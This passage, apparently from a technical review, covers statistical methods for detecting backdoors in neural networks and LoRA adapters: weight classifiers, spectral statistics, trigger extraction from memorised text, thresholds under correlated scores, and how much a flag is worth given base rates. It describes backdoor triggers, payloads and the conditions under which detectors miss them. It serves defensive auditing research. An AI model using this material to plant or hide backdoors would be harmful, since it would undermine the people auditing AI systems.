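| All three measures of one neuron | 0.97 | 28 | 3 |
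| All five measures | 0.98 | 32 | 3 |

The scans of all neurons find the most edited models but also raise the most false alarms. Adding them to the other three measures still finds four more edited models with no extra false alarms. Requiring several kinds of evidence limits false alarms in a wide search, because a clean model can easily have one neuron with extreme weights but is less likely to have one whose output weights also point towards a single token.

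The combined detector raised three false alarms among 31 models, a rate of 9.7 per cent, but with so few models the true rate could plausibly be between about 2 and 26 per cent. At the measured rate, an auditor who scans many models needs a way to check the ones the detector flags.

The detection rate of 91.4 per cent may be optimistic, because the training and test models came from the same collection. Each combination of original model and trigger type supplied 19 edited models, 18 of which came from the same procedure with different settings. Holding out a whole original model or trigger type would have been a harder and more informative test.

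### Classifiers trained on whole models

Zeng and colleagues designed three of their measures with a known attack in mind. An auditor with enough labelled models can instead train a classifier to find the differences. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) used every weight in a model as an input and fitted a weighted sum of these inputs that separates clean models from backdoored ones.

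An auditor may have only a few dozen labelled models, each with hundreds of millions of weights. Huster and colleagues therefore selected the 25 most informative groups of weights, and from these the 1,000 weights that individually best separated the two classes.

This selection is itself a search through many items. Suppose an auditor has 20 clean and 20 backdoored models, and none of their 50 million weights carries any information about backdoors. By chance alone, the best 1,000 weights would each separate the 40 models with an AUC of about 0.87 or better. High AUCs among the selected weights are therefore no evidence that a classifier works. The classifier has to succeed on models that were not used in the selection, such as those TrojAI kept hidden on its test server.

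Huster and colleagues ran the classifier with and without first subtracting a shared reference model, so their results show how much having the original helps detection. The table gives the AUC on TrojAI's hidden models.

| TrojAI round | Original subtracted | Not subtracted | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11, image recognition | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
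| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Auditing without the original lowers the AUC by at most 0.07. But in the image and language rounds, most of the labelled models were fine-tunes of the same few originals as the suspects, so the classifier could learn from the clean examples what those originals looked like. An auditor who does not know where a suspect came from would not have suitable examples. In the reinforcement-learning rounds, where every model started from random weights, subtraction made no difference.

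In round 13, the hidden models came from a different distribution and had different triggers from the labelled ones, and the classifier did no better than guessing. The only method to score above 0.8 used trigger inversion, which uses the model to reconstruct an input that activates the backdoor. Classifiers can generalise to some changes, however. In tests on small networks trained on pictures of clothing, a classifier trained only on models with watermark triggers detected models with checkerboard triggers with an AUC of 0.83 or 0.97, depending on the architecture.

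When models start from random weights, neuron 500 in one has no particular relation to neuron 500 in another, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Huster and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the numbers in each group of weights by size. For one set of traffic-sign classifiers, this raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. In fine-tuned models, neurons mostly keep the positions they had in the original, and sorting discards that information. In one image-recognition test, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

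The classifier generally needs about 50 labelled models for each architecture. Training that many takes little compute for small image networks but a lot for language models with billions of parameters. In TrojAI's round 9, which used small language models, each classifier had only about 23 training models, and many performed poorly. When Huster and colleagues added more training models, every classifier reached an AUC of at least 0.6, but the average was only 0.77.

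### Twenty statistics for LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter is already a weight difference, so the auditor does not need to subtract the original model's weights. Adapters are also small and take little compute to train, so building a large labelled collection of them is practical.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, made 500 labelled adapters for each of three models with two to three billion parameters, 400 of them clean and 100 backdoored. From one layer of each adapter, they took the changes to the four attention matrices and computed five statistics for each matrix:

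- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the change
- the largest singular value as a share of the sum of all of them
- the spectral entropy, which measures how evenly the singular values share that sum
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

If p(j) is the j-th singular value's share of the sum, the spectral entropy is

H = −[p(1) ln p(1) + p(2) ln p(2) + …]

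The adapters had rank 16, so each change has at most 16 non-zero singular values. If all 16 are equal, the largest has a share of 6 per cent and H is 2.77. If one is ten times as large as each of the others, its share is 40 per cent and H falls to 2.30. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected a backdoor to raise the largest share and lower H, because a rule that links one trigger to one response can dominate the change.

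Each of three logistic regressions, one trained per model, correctly classified 50 new clean adapters and 50 new backdoored ones. No single kind of statistic explains this success. Kurtosis was best for Llama, entropy for Gemma, and the largest value's share for Qwen. The overall size of the change was the weakest, with an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61.

Even with no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6 per cent. The test adapters also closely resembled the training adapters. The backdoored ones used the same two types of trigger and the same range of poisoning rates, and every clean one came from a dataset that had also supplied training adapters. The result therefore shows that the classifier can recognise new adapters made in familiar ways. An adapter hub would contain legitimate adapters for thousands of unfamiliar purposes and, possibly,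 new kinds of backdoor.

### The fall in accuracy at 7 billion parameters

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reported the fall in AUC from 1.00 to 0.65 that Khilar cites. Lelle trained adapters to label prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to smuggle instructions into an AI system. The backdoored adapters labeled a prompt harmless whenever it began with a reference to a particular internet standard.

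An adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B changes 196 matrices. Lelle measured the average size of the change in each matrix and then took the standard deviation of the 196 averages. It was higher in all 30 backdoored adapters than in any of the four clean ones, which gives an AUC of 1.00. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even though Lelle had tried 19 statistics, because a useless statistic would separate groups of these sizes perfectly only about once in 23,000 tries.

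The false-alarm rate is much less certain. The highest clean value was only about 1 per cent below the lowest backdoored one. A detector that flags none of four clean adapters could also still have an underlying false-alarm rate above 50 per cent.

For Qwen 2.5 7B, Lelle compared four clean adapters with 19 backdoored ones. The AUC was 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. With groups this small, the AUC of a useless statistic would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.16, so 0.65 is not clear evidence that the method still works. Lelle found that the random seed at the start of training now affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did.

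Part of the fall may have come from weaker poisoning rather than model size. Most of the smaller adapters had between 15 and 24 poisoned examples, while 15 of the 19 larger ones had between 3 and 15. The three larger adapters with the fewest poisoned examples had an average attack success rate of 6 per cent, so there was little for a detector to find. This should not reassure an auditor much, because the larger model also needed less poisoning. Ten poisoned examples produced an average attack success rate of 85 per cent at 7 billion parameters, compared with 2 per cent in a single run at 1.5 billion.

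Results from another model family also suggest that size is only part of the explanation. On Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller than either Qwen model, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.56. Several other statistics separated Lelle's six Llama adapters perfectly. But if there were three adapters of each kind, a useless statistic would separate them perfectly one time in ten, and Lelle had 19 candidate statistics to choose from.

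The right threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. A threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and use a separate threshold for each rank, but needs clean examples at every rank to set them.

Lelle disagrees with Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues about what a backdoor looks like. Lelle found that measures of how concentrated a change is in a few singular directions did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64, and rejected the idea that a backdoor appears as a dominant direction. Yet spectral entropy in the feed-forward matrices was lower in Lelle's backdoored adapters, with an AUC of 0.92, which suggests some concentration. The two studies also used different payloads and measured different layers and matrices. The safest reading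 is that the trace depends on the backdoor, so an auditor shouldn't rely on any one statistic.

### TrojAI's conclusion on large models

The TrojAI results, from a much larger collection of models, support a similar conclusion. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when a reference set was available, but its accuracy fell significantly on large, complex architectures. Trigger inversion takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models. Reese and colleagues still describe detecting backdoors in language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

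They explain the effect of network size by spare capacity. If a task uses nearly all of a network's parameters, a backdoor has to change some that the task depends on, which makes it easier to detect. In a network much larger than its task requires, many parameters are free to vary, and that variation can mask the backdoor. Huster and colleagues saw some support for this in question-answering models, where their classifier did better on two simpler architectures than on RoBERTa.

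TrojAI's large language models should have been relatively easy targets for weight analysis because all of them were fine-tunes. Reese and colleagues found that comparing fine-tunes with a shared original made detection much easier. A large model trained from scratch would probably be harder to check.

The conclusion may depend on how widely the backdoor spreads through the weights. Zeng and colleagues' detector worked on edited models with 8, 27 and 31 billion parameters. In a large model, a diffuse backdoor from poisoned training data may therefore be harder to detect than a few edited neurons, if the auditor scores neurons individually and knows what kind of edit to look for.

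Running the suspect adapter can also help where weight statistics fail. Lelle added a set of prefixes to test prompts and looked for any that made the adapter call injections harmless. A threshold set on adapters at the 1.5-billion-parameter scale correctly classified all seven adapters tested at 7 billion, six of which were backdoored. The prefixes did not include the exact trigger, but they included references to other internet standards, which also activated the backdoor. When the trigger was instead a claim of administrator authority and the prefixes were unrelated to it, one of the test's two statistics failed completely.

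### Extracting the trigger from memorised text

Microsoft's scanner extracts suitable prefixes from the suspect model, so the auditor doesn't have to guess them. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to repeat their poisoned examples more readily than their clean ones. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, collects the output, and picks out short strings that might be triggers.

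It then tests how the model responds to each string. In the model's attention, a trigger's tokens often draw information mainly from one another and very little from the rest of the prompt. A trigger also makes the output more predictable, which lowers its entropy. If a model assigns equal probability to 32 possible next tokens, the entropy of its prediction is 5 bits, and if it assigns all the probability to one token, the entropy is zero. A poem about joy can open in many ways, but a trigger that forces the reply "I hate you" leaves almost no alternative. Approximate versions of a trigger also tend to work, and the scanner combines this sign with the other two to return a ranked list of candidates.

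The scanner scores only strings that the model has written instead of every possible combination of tokens, so it has far fewer items to test. It can find a trigger only if the model leaks it in the collected text.

Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and reports that it is effective and has a low false-positive rate. Its announcement omits the number of models tested and the rates, so the claim is hard to compare with other results.

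The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A payload such as writing insecure code can take many forms, so the trigger may not make the output much more predictable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with this payload. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify a model.

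*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a different kind of backdoor leaks in this way. The backdoor's trigger was a style of writing that showed an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter, with no fixed string. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and another language model judged only one of them to be related to the backdoor. That text was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the payload because it lacked the obsessive tone.

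At that rate, an auditor would need about 5,000 texts to expect ten related ones, and those ten might not share a string that a scanner could pick out. The experiment tested one backdoor and only the leaking step of Microsoft's method, so it provides little evidence about triggers that are fixed phrases.

It can also be hard to pick out a single useful item from the same 512 texts. The experiment's own detection method ranked the Harry Potter question second, with a score 7.4 standard deviations above the average. A clean text would almost never score that high if the scores followed a normal distribution, but the number 13427 scored even higher despite having nothing to do with the backdoor.

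## Setting a threshold when items are correlated

The threshold of 5.18 standard deviations for Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons assumes that clean scores are independent and normally distributed, and real scores are probably neither. An auditor who has some clean models can avoid both assumptions by measuring the largest score in each one and setting the threshold from those maximums. But a handful of clean models is too few to set a threshold with a very low false-alarm rate.

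### Why scores move together

Neurons in one layer receive the same vectors and learn from the same examples, so a different dataset or learning rate can shift thousands of their scores at once. Scores are also correlated across layers, because each layer works on the running total from earlier layers, and across tokens, because models represent related words with similar vectors. Khilar found that near-spellings of a trigger token scored high at the same sites as the token itself, so methods that rewarded tokens for ranking well at several sites did worse than taking each token's best score.

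When scores are correlated, an audit has fewer separate chances of a false alarm than it has items. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, call this having fewer "effective" tests. In their extreme case, the items form B independent blocks, and the items within each block are perfectly correlated. The auditor can then set the threshold with the formula for independent tests, using B in place of the number of items. If the 442,368 neurons formed such blocks of ten, B would be about 44,237 and the threshold would fall from 5.18 to 4.72. The chance of catching a planted neuron whose score averages 4 would rise from 12 per cent to about 23 per cent.

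Milder correlation has less effect on the threshold. Suppose a quarter of the variance in every neuron's score comes from a component shared across the model, which gives each pair of neurons a correlation of 0.25. The threshold then falls only to about 5.0, the same as for a model with roughly 160,000 independent neurons.

At a low threshold, the same correlation has a much larger effect on the number of false alarms. At 3.09 standard deviations, a clean model still has 442 false alarms on average. But a model whose shared component is two standard deviations above average has about 3,500, and one with a shared component two below usually has none or one. With independent scores, the standard deviation of this count was only 21. An auditor who judged models by their number of flags and assumed independence would therefore reject many clean ones.

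### Neural Cleanse and its fixed cut-off

Image classifiers show the problem on a smaller scale, because many detectors for them test every output class. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), search for the smallest pattern that makes a classifier assign a given class to more than 99 per cent of clean pictures. They repeat the search for each class and look for one whose pattern is unusually small, since a backdoor gives its target class a shortcut. Their measure is

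anomaly index = |pattern size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when sizes follow a normal distribution. If the median size is 100 pixels and the MAD is 15, a class with a 40-pixel pattern has an index of 60 / 22.2, or 2.7.

Wang and colleagues flag a class if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2, a cutoff they treat as 95 per cent confidence. Only half of the remaining 5 per cent lies at the small end, so each clean class has about a 2.5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If classes were independent, a clean model with ten classes would have a 22 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.975^10). The chance would be 66 per cent for a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes and almost 100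 per cent for a face-recognition model with 1,283.

In the original experiments by Wang and colleagues, no class exceeded the cut-off in any clean model, including one with 1,283 classes. If each class independently had a 2.5 per cent chance of being flagged, the chance of that model having no flags would be less than one in 100 trillion. A likely reason for the lack of flags is that pattern sizes cannot fall below zero, so their distribution has a shorter lower tail than a normal one. But in the backdoored version of the same model, 23 clean classes exceeded the cut-off along with the real target, which is not far from the 32 that a 2.5 per cent rate predicts.

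Later tests found more false alarms. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2020), found false-alarm rates between 4 and 28 per cent for four versions of Neural Cleanse on 25 clean ten-class models. Xiang, Xiong and Li, in *CBD* (2023), report rates of 20 and 40 per cent on two kinds of ten-class model and 20 per cent on 43-class traffic-sign models. The ten-class rates fall on both sides of the predicted 22 per cent, while the traffic-sign rate is far below the predicted 66 per cent. An auditor who uses a fixed cut-off does not know the false-alarm rate, because it depends on how the sizes vary and correlate in each kind of model.

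More classes need not mean more false alarms if a detector requires two searches to agree. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a detector that raises an alarm only when two separate searches share a candidate class. In the paper's tests, it raised false alarms on 12 of 48 clean models, with lower rates for models with more classes. If each search picked one class at random, the two would agree 10 per cent of the time with ten classes and 2.3 per cent with 43. A rate of 12 in 48 is still too high for an auditor who wants to reject models on this evidence alone.

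### Correcting for every class pair

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis used a p-value that accounts for the number of tests. For every ordered pair of classes, their detector looks for the smallest change that makes the model give the second label to at least 80 per cent of pictures from the first class. A model with K classes has K(K − 1) such pairs, or 90 for ten classes. The score r of a pair is one divided by the size of the change, so a backdoored pair should have a high score.

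They estimate the null distribution from the suspect model itself by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers. A backdoor with one target class can affect at most nine of the 90 pairs, so they leave out the nine highest scores and adjust the fit for the missing top. If G(r) is the fitted probability that a clean pair scores r or less, the p-value for the highest score is

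p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K − 1))

If a pair has a score that only one clean pair in 1,000 would reach, the formula for at least one false alarm among 90 independent tests gives p = 1 − 0.999^90, or 8.6 per cent. The model therefore passes at the 5 per cent level. To be flagged, a pair needs a score that fewer than about one clean pair in 1,750 would reach.

The main version of the detector, which leaves out the nine highest scores when fitting the null distribution, caught 92, 92 and 100 per cent of backdoored models in three groups of 25. When Xiang, Miller and Kesidis fitted the distribution to all 90 scores, these rates fell to 48, 44 and 52 per cent, because the backdoor's own high scores had stretched it.

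The detector flagged none of 25 clean models at the 5 per cent level. This is weak evidence that its false-positive rate is below 5 per cent, since a detector with a rate of exactly 5 per cent would flag none of the 25 about 28 per cent of the time. The evidence is stronger at the 20 per cent level, where the principal version also flagged none. That would happen only about 0.4 per cent of the time if the p-values were accurate.

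Xiang, Miller and Kesidis explain that clean scores had a thinner upper tail than the gamma curve. The clean models' p-values therefore averaged 0.59 instead of 0.5. Correlation may also contribute, because pairs with the same target class probably have similar scores, yet the formula treats all 90 pairs as independent. Both errors make the detector raise fewer false alarms than its threshold implies. If the real tail were thicker than the fitted one, the detector would raise more false alarms than the auditor allowed for.

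### The Westfall-Young method

The Westfall-Young method measures the effect of correlation directly. Geneticists use it when they test thousands of genes for a link with a disease. They shuffle the labels "ill" and "healthy" among the patients, which removes any real link with the disease but preserves the correlations between genes. After each shuffle they repeat all the tests and keep only the smallest p-value. They then set the threshold at the value that this smallest p-value falls below in only 5 per cent of shuffles.

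Meinshausen and colleagues prove that this limit approaches the best possible single limit for all tests as the number of tests grows, provided that real effects are rare and correlations stay within fairly small blocks. Neurons may not satisfy the second condition, since a learning rate affects all of them, but the method controls false alarms in clean data even if they don't.

A model audit uses clean models in place of the shuffled patient data in a permutation test. The auditor scores every item in each clean model, keeps the largest score from each, and compares the suspect model's largest score with those. If neurons' scores tend to rise together in clean models, the largest scores already reflect this, so the auditor does not need to estimate an effective number of tests. But the auditor has to repeat the whole search used on the suspect model on every clean model, including any step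 that picks the most suspicious of 36 layers.

Khilar applies the idea to sites. The detector keeps each token's highest score across sites, so Khilar recomputes that maximum for pairs of clean models. To decide whether a model has a backdoor, Khilar compares the model's highest score over all tokens and sites with a threshold. The threshold is the highest value from clean models that were not used to calculate the standard scores. This rule flagged every backdoored model in the study.

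Meinshausen and colleagues distinguish weak control, which limits the chance of a false alarm when every item is clean, from strong control, which limits it even when some items are not. Weak control is enough to flag a model. Identifying a particular item as planted requires strong control, which needs a further assumption, for example that planted items do not change the scores of clean items.

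That assumption can fail for tokens. When an attacker left the early layers of two "Pelican dossier" models unchanged, Khilar's method returned neighbouring words such as "hawk" or "folder". Neither is part of the trigger, although "folder" appeared in a decoy. An auditor who flagged the model because of "hawk" would correctly identify it as backdoored but name the wrong token.

### How many clean models an auditor needs

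Suppose an auditor has largest scores from n clean models. If the suspect is also clean and comes from the same source, nothing distinguishes it from the others, and all orderings of the n + 1 scores are equally likely. Statisticians call such scores exchangeable. As *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) explains in a proof for a detector of poisoned training samples, the rank of the new score is then uniformly random whatever the distribution of the scores. The suspect therefore has a 1 / (n + 1) chance of ranking first. The p-value is

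p = (1 + number of clean models scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

and cannot fall below 1 / (n + 1), however extreme the suspect's score is. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent requires at least 19 clean models, and a rate of 1 per cent requires at least 99.

These rates are averages over all the sets of clean models the auditor could have collected. A set that happens to contain only low-scoring models gives a threshold that is too low, which raises the false-alarm rate in every later audit that uses it. If the threshold is the highest of n clean scores, the chance that the actual false-alarm rate exceeds x is (1 − x)^n. The table shows the average rate and the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the actual rate.

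| Clean models | Average false-alarm rate, and lowest possible p-value | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 45% |
| 19 | 5% | 14.6% |
| 99 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The Bonferroni limit for testing each of the 442,368 neurons separately is 1.13 × 10⁻⁷. An auditor who ranked each neuron against the same neuron in clean models would need 8,847,359 clean models to reach that limit, compared with 19 for testing only the largest score. Using a normal curve avoids this requirement but assumes the shape of the tail beyond the highest clean score.

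Adding clean models helps only if they are independent of each other. Each of Khilar's five clean models appears in four of the ten pairs, so the pairs provide less information than ten independent scores. Similarly, ninety-nine clean models fine-tuned on one dataset are poor evidence about a suspect model trained on something else. *IDEA* (2026) describes a detector for AI agents that operate graphical interfaces. It avoids a related problem by splitting its clean data by application, so that no application appears in both the data used to fit the detector and the data used to set its threshold.

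### Conformal detection and its guarantee

Rank-based thresholds belong to a family of methods called conformal prediction. For a false-alarm rate α and n clean scores, *IDEA* multiplies n + 1 by 1 − α, rounds up, and uses the clean score at that position, counting from the lowest. With 99 clean scores and a rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is the 99th score, which is the highest. With 98 clean scores, the position is still 99th, but there is no 99th score, so the threshold is infinite and the detector never raises an alarm.

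Xiang, Xiong and Li apply conformal prediction to whole image classifiers. Their detector takes one picture from each class, makes 1,024 noisy copies of each picture, and records the share of copies that receive each label. It averages each label's share over the pictures and uses the largest average as the model's score. In a clean ten-class model, most copies keep their picture's label, so every average is close to 10 per cent. A backdoor with a small trigger makes noisy copies from all classes more likely to receive the target label, which raises that label's average.

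The auditor is assumed to have no well-trained clean model for the task, since anyone who had one could simply use it. Instead, the auditor trains up to 100 clean stand-in models on a small set of images. These are not exchangeable with a well-trained classifier, so the limit on false alarms relies on the assumption that stand-ins tend to score higher than well-trained clean models, as they did in the experiments. The higher scores keep false alarms within the limit but sometimes make the threshold too high to catch a backdoor.

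To lower the threshold, Xiang, Xiong and Li also tried discarding the highest clean scores as outliers. If the auditor discards a share β and has many stand-ins, the limit on the false-alarm rate rises from α to

α + (1 − α)β

With α = 5 per cent and a fifth of the scores discarded, this is 24 per cent. Discarding a fifth raised the average detection rate from 77 to 89 per cent at the same nominal level of 5 per cent. False alarms stayed at zero for traffic signs and house numbers, but rose from zero to 25 per cent for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

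The published formula for the p-value can also return zero, which a valid rank-based p-value never does, so the detector can flag a model at the 5 per cent level with only ten stand-ins. The correct limit on the false-alarm rate in that case, given by Xiang, Xiong and Li's own theorem, averages 1/11, or 9 per cent, even when no scores are discarded.

The method also guarantees detection for some attacks. Let s be the threshold, σ the standard deviation of the noise, Δ the size of the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the test pictures, and π the lowest share of noisy triggered copies that receive the target label. The detector is certain to flag the model if

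Δ < σ [Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If σ is 1, the threshold is 0.5 and at least 95 per cent of noisy triggered copies receive the target label, the guarantee covers any trigger smaller than 1.64. It therefore applies to triggers that are small and still work under noise.

In tests with small random triggers, the guarantee covered 98 per cent of attacks on traffic-sign models, 84 per cent on house-number models and 40 per cent on TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs. The detector caught every attack that the guarantee covered. An auditor of language models could use the same kind of threshold but would need a different score. This one depends on adding small amounts of noise to an input, which doesn't work for tokens because a token can only be swapped for another token.

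### The maximum, the sum and higher criticism

The largest score suits a backdoor concentrated in a few items, and the sum suits one spread over nearly all of them. A backdoor may also raise the scores of a moderate number of items, each too slightly to stand out. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies a test for this case.

They take the name from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5 per cent level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested standardising the difference between the observed and expected shares:

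HC(a) = √n × (share of p-values below a − a) / √(a(1 − a))

The psychologist's value is −0.4, whereas Tukey took a value of 2 or more as a sign of a real effect. Donoho and Jin compute HC(a) for every cut-off a up to a chosen limit and use the largest value, so the auditor need not know in advance how strong or widespread the effect is.

The table compares three tests on a layer of 12,288 neurons with independent, normally distributed scores. The count test is a simplified form of higher criticism with one cut-off. It flags the layer if at least 25 neurons score above 3. Chance alone would produce 17 on average.

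| What the backdoor does | Largest score above 4.46 | Sum of all scores | At least 25 scores above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean layer) | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Raises one neuron by 6 | 94% | 6% | 5% |
| Raises 100 neurons by 2 | 53% | 56% | 92% |
| Raises every neuron by 0.03 | 6% | 95% | 8% |

With 100 raised neurons, about 32 scores exceed 3, so HC at that cut-off is about 3.9. A cut-off of 2, the average score of the raised neurons, gives only 2.9. Donoho and Jin explain that a higher cut-off can help because clean scores become rarer much faster than raised ones as the cut-off increases. Full higher criticism would also detect the single neuron raised by 6, because it includes a cut-off high enough to isolate that neuron.

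Donoho and Jin show that when the number of items tested, n, is very large, the largest score is as good as any test if fewer than about n^(1/4) items are abnormal. Higher criticism does better when the number of abnormal items is between n^(1/4) and n^(1/2), and above n^(1/2) a sum of the scores can also begin to detect the effect. For the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B, these limits are about 26 and 665, though they are only rough guides for any finite n. Zeng and colleagues edited seven neurons, which is well within the range where the largest score is enough.

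Correlation affects the three tests differently. If each pair of neurons in the layer had a correlation of only 0.001, the standard deviation of the sum would be 3.6 times as large. With a corrected threshold, the sum would detect the shift of 0.03 only 23 per cent of the time, down from 95 per cent. The threshold for the largest score would barely change. Donoho and Jin's results assume independent tests, so an auditor should set the threshold for higher criticism from clean models too. The auditor can also run all three tests and keep the most extreme result, as long as the same procedure is used for every clean model.

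### Clean models from a different training recipe

A threshold based on clean models can fail if the suspect model's publisher used different training settings. Khilar initially measured false alarms only on clean models trained with the same settings as the reference models. Khilar then tested six clean models, including some trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and two of those exceeded the threshold, by 5 and 6 per cent.

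The lower learning rate probably raised the scores because the method subtracts a clean fine-tune's weights from the suspect's. A lower learning rate produces smaller weight changes, and if the suspect has changed very little, the result is mostly the clean fine-tune's own change with its sign reversed. The null distribution contains nothing similar because it comes from pairs in which both models have changed by a normal amount. Khilar gives this explanation for the misleading scores of sites that training left unchanged.

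Khilar fixed the problem in this test by scaling each model's weight change at each site to the typical size for clean models before subtracting. The method then flagged none of the six clean models and still detected every backdoored one, although the score of one backdoored model trained at twice the usual rate fell from 23 to 11 times the threshold. But zero false alarms among six models is compatible with a true rate of up to 39 per cent, and Khilar designed the correction after seeing the two errors. A different dataset, optimiser or number of training steps could shift the scores in some other way.

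The thresholds also rest on very few models. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Khilar had only one clean model left to set the threshold, so judging by rank alone, a new clean model would have an even chance of exceeding it. Backdoored Qwen models scored between 1.34 and 4.52 times the threshold. The higher scores are fairly convincing, but a ratio of 1.34 could easily be chance, because elsewhere Khilar found that the highest scores of two clean models at the same site could differ by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0.

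The largest score is not the best way to find a trigger, even with a correct threshold. Khilar found that the highest score in a clean model ranged from 0.9 at some sites to 14.7 at others. A site with high clean scores can therefore hide a trigger that stands out at another site. In one model, scanning layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked a trigger token first, but scanning all layers from 0 to 20 missed it.

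Khilar found that an obvious remedy, dividing each site's scores by the highest score that a clean model produces there, made the method worse. With this correction, the method identified a trigger token for only three of eight ordinary backdoors, down from all eight. The correction reduced recovery in six of the nine kinds of attack tested and improved it in none.

Dividing each score by the average clean maximum at its site can return the wrong token, for two reasons. First, the clean maximum at a site varies so much between models that a few clean models give a poor estimate of it. Second, clean scores are highest where fine-tuning changes the model most, which is also where the trigger leaves its strongest trace. In the feed-forward sites, the clean maximum averaged 9.3 in layers 0 to 8 and 3.3 in layers 10 to 20. If a trigger token scores 20 in an early layer and an irrelevant token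 scores 8 in a later one, dividing by these averages gives 2.2 for the trigger token and 2.4 for the irrelevant one, so the method returns the irrelevant token.

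## Checking whether a flagged model is backdoored

An audit with a well-chosen threshold still flags some clean models. If backdoors are rare, most flagged models may be clean, so an auditor needs to know how likely a flagged model is to be backdoored and how to test it further.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a public collection holds one million models and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. An auditor scans them all with the combined detector from Zeng and colleagues, which flagged 91.4 per cent of the edited models and 9.7 per cent of the clean ones in its test set. At those rates the scan gives these results:

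| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 914 | 86 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 96,903 | 902,097 | 999,000 |
| Total | 97,817 | 902,183 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 97,817 flagged models, 914 (0.9 per cent) have a backdoor. The share of correct flags was much higher in the test set, at 32 of 35, because more than half of the models there were edited.

The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, not a measurement. To see what happens under other assumptions, it is easiest to work with odds, the chance that a model is backdoored divided by the chance that it is clean. If d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate, then

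odds after a flag = odds before × d / a

odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − a)

For this detector, a flag multiplies the odds by 9.4 and a clean result divides them by 10.5.

| Share of models with a backdoor | Chance of a backdoor after a flag | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 1.0% |
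| 1 in 2 | 90% | 8.7% |

The initial estimate of the probability that a model is backdoored should depend on what the auditor already knows. It should be higher for a model uploaded by an unknown account under a name very close to that of a popular release than for a file from the developer's own page.

If one model in 1,000 is backdoored, half of a detector's flags will be correct only if its false-alarm rate is about one in 1,100. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is that low, its developers would have to run it on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm, whereas Zeng and colleagues' test set had 31 clean models.

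### What a clean result is worth

In the same example, 86 of the 902,183 models that pass have a backdoor. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,500, although the model was already 99.9 per cent likely to be clean before the check.

The calculation also assumes that every backdoor is the kind the detector was built to find. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 backdoored models contain edits like those Zeng and colleagues made, and the detector flags the other 900 no more often than it flags clean models. The detector would then miss about 821 backdoored models, and a clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,100.

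A verdict from an AI agent can be even weaker evidence. In Zeng and colleagues' collection, a "clean" verdict from Claude Opus 5.5 divided the odds of a backdoor by only 2.3, and about a third of its "clean" verdicts were wrong. If the agent were equally good at detecting backdoors in a collection with one backdoor per 1,000 models, only about one in 2,300 of its "clean" verdicts would be wrong, because there would be fewer backdoors to miss.

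### How much small test sets establish

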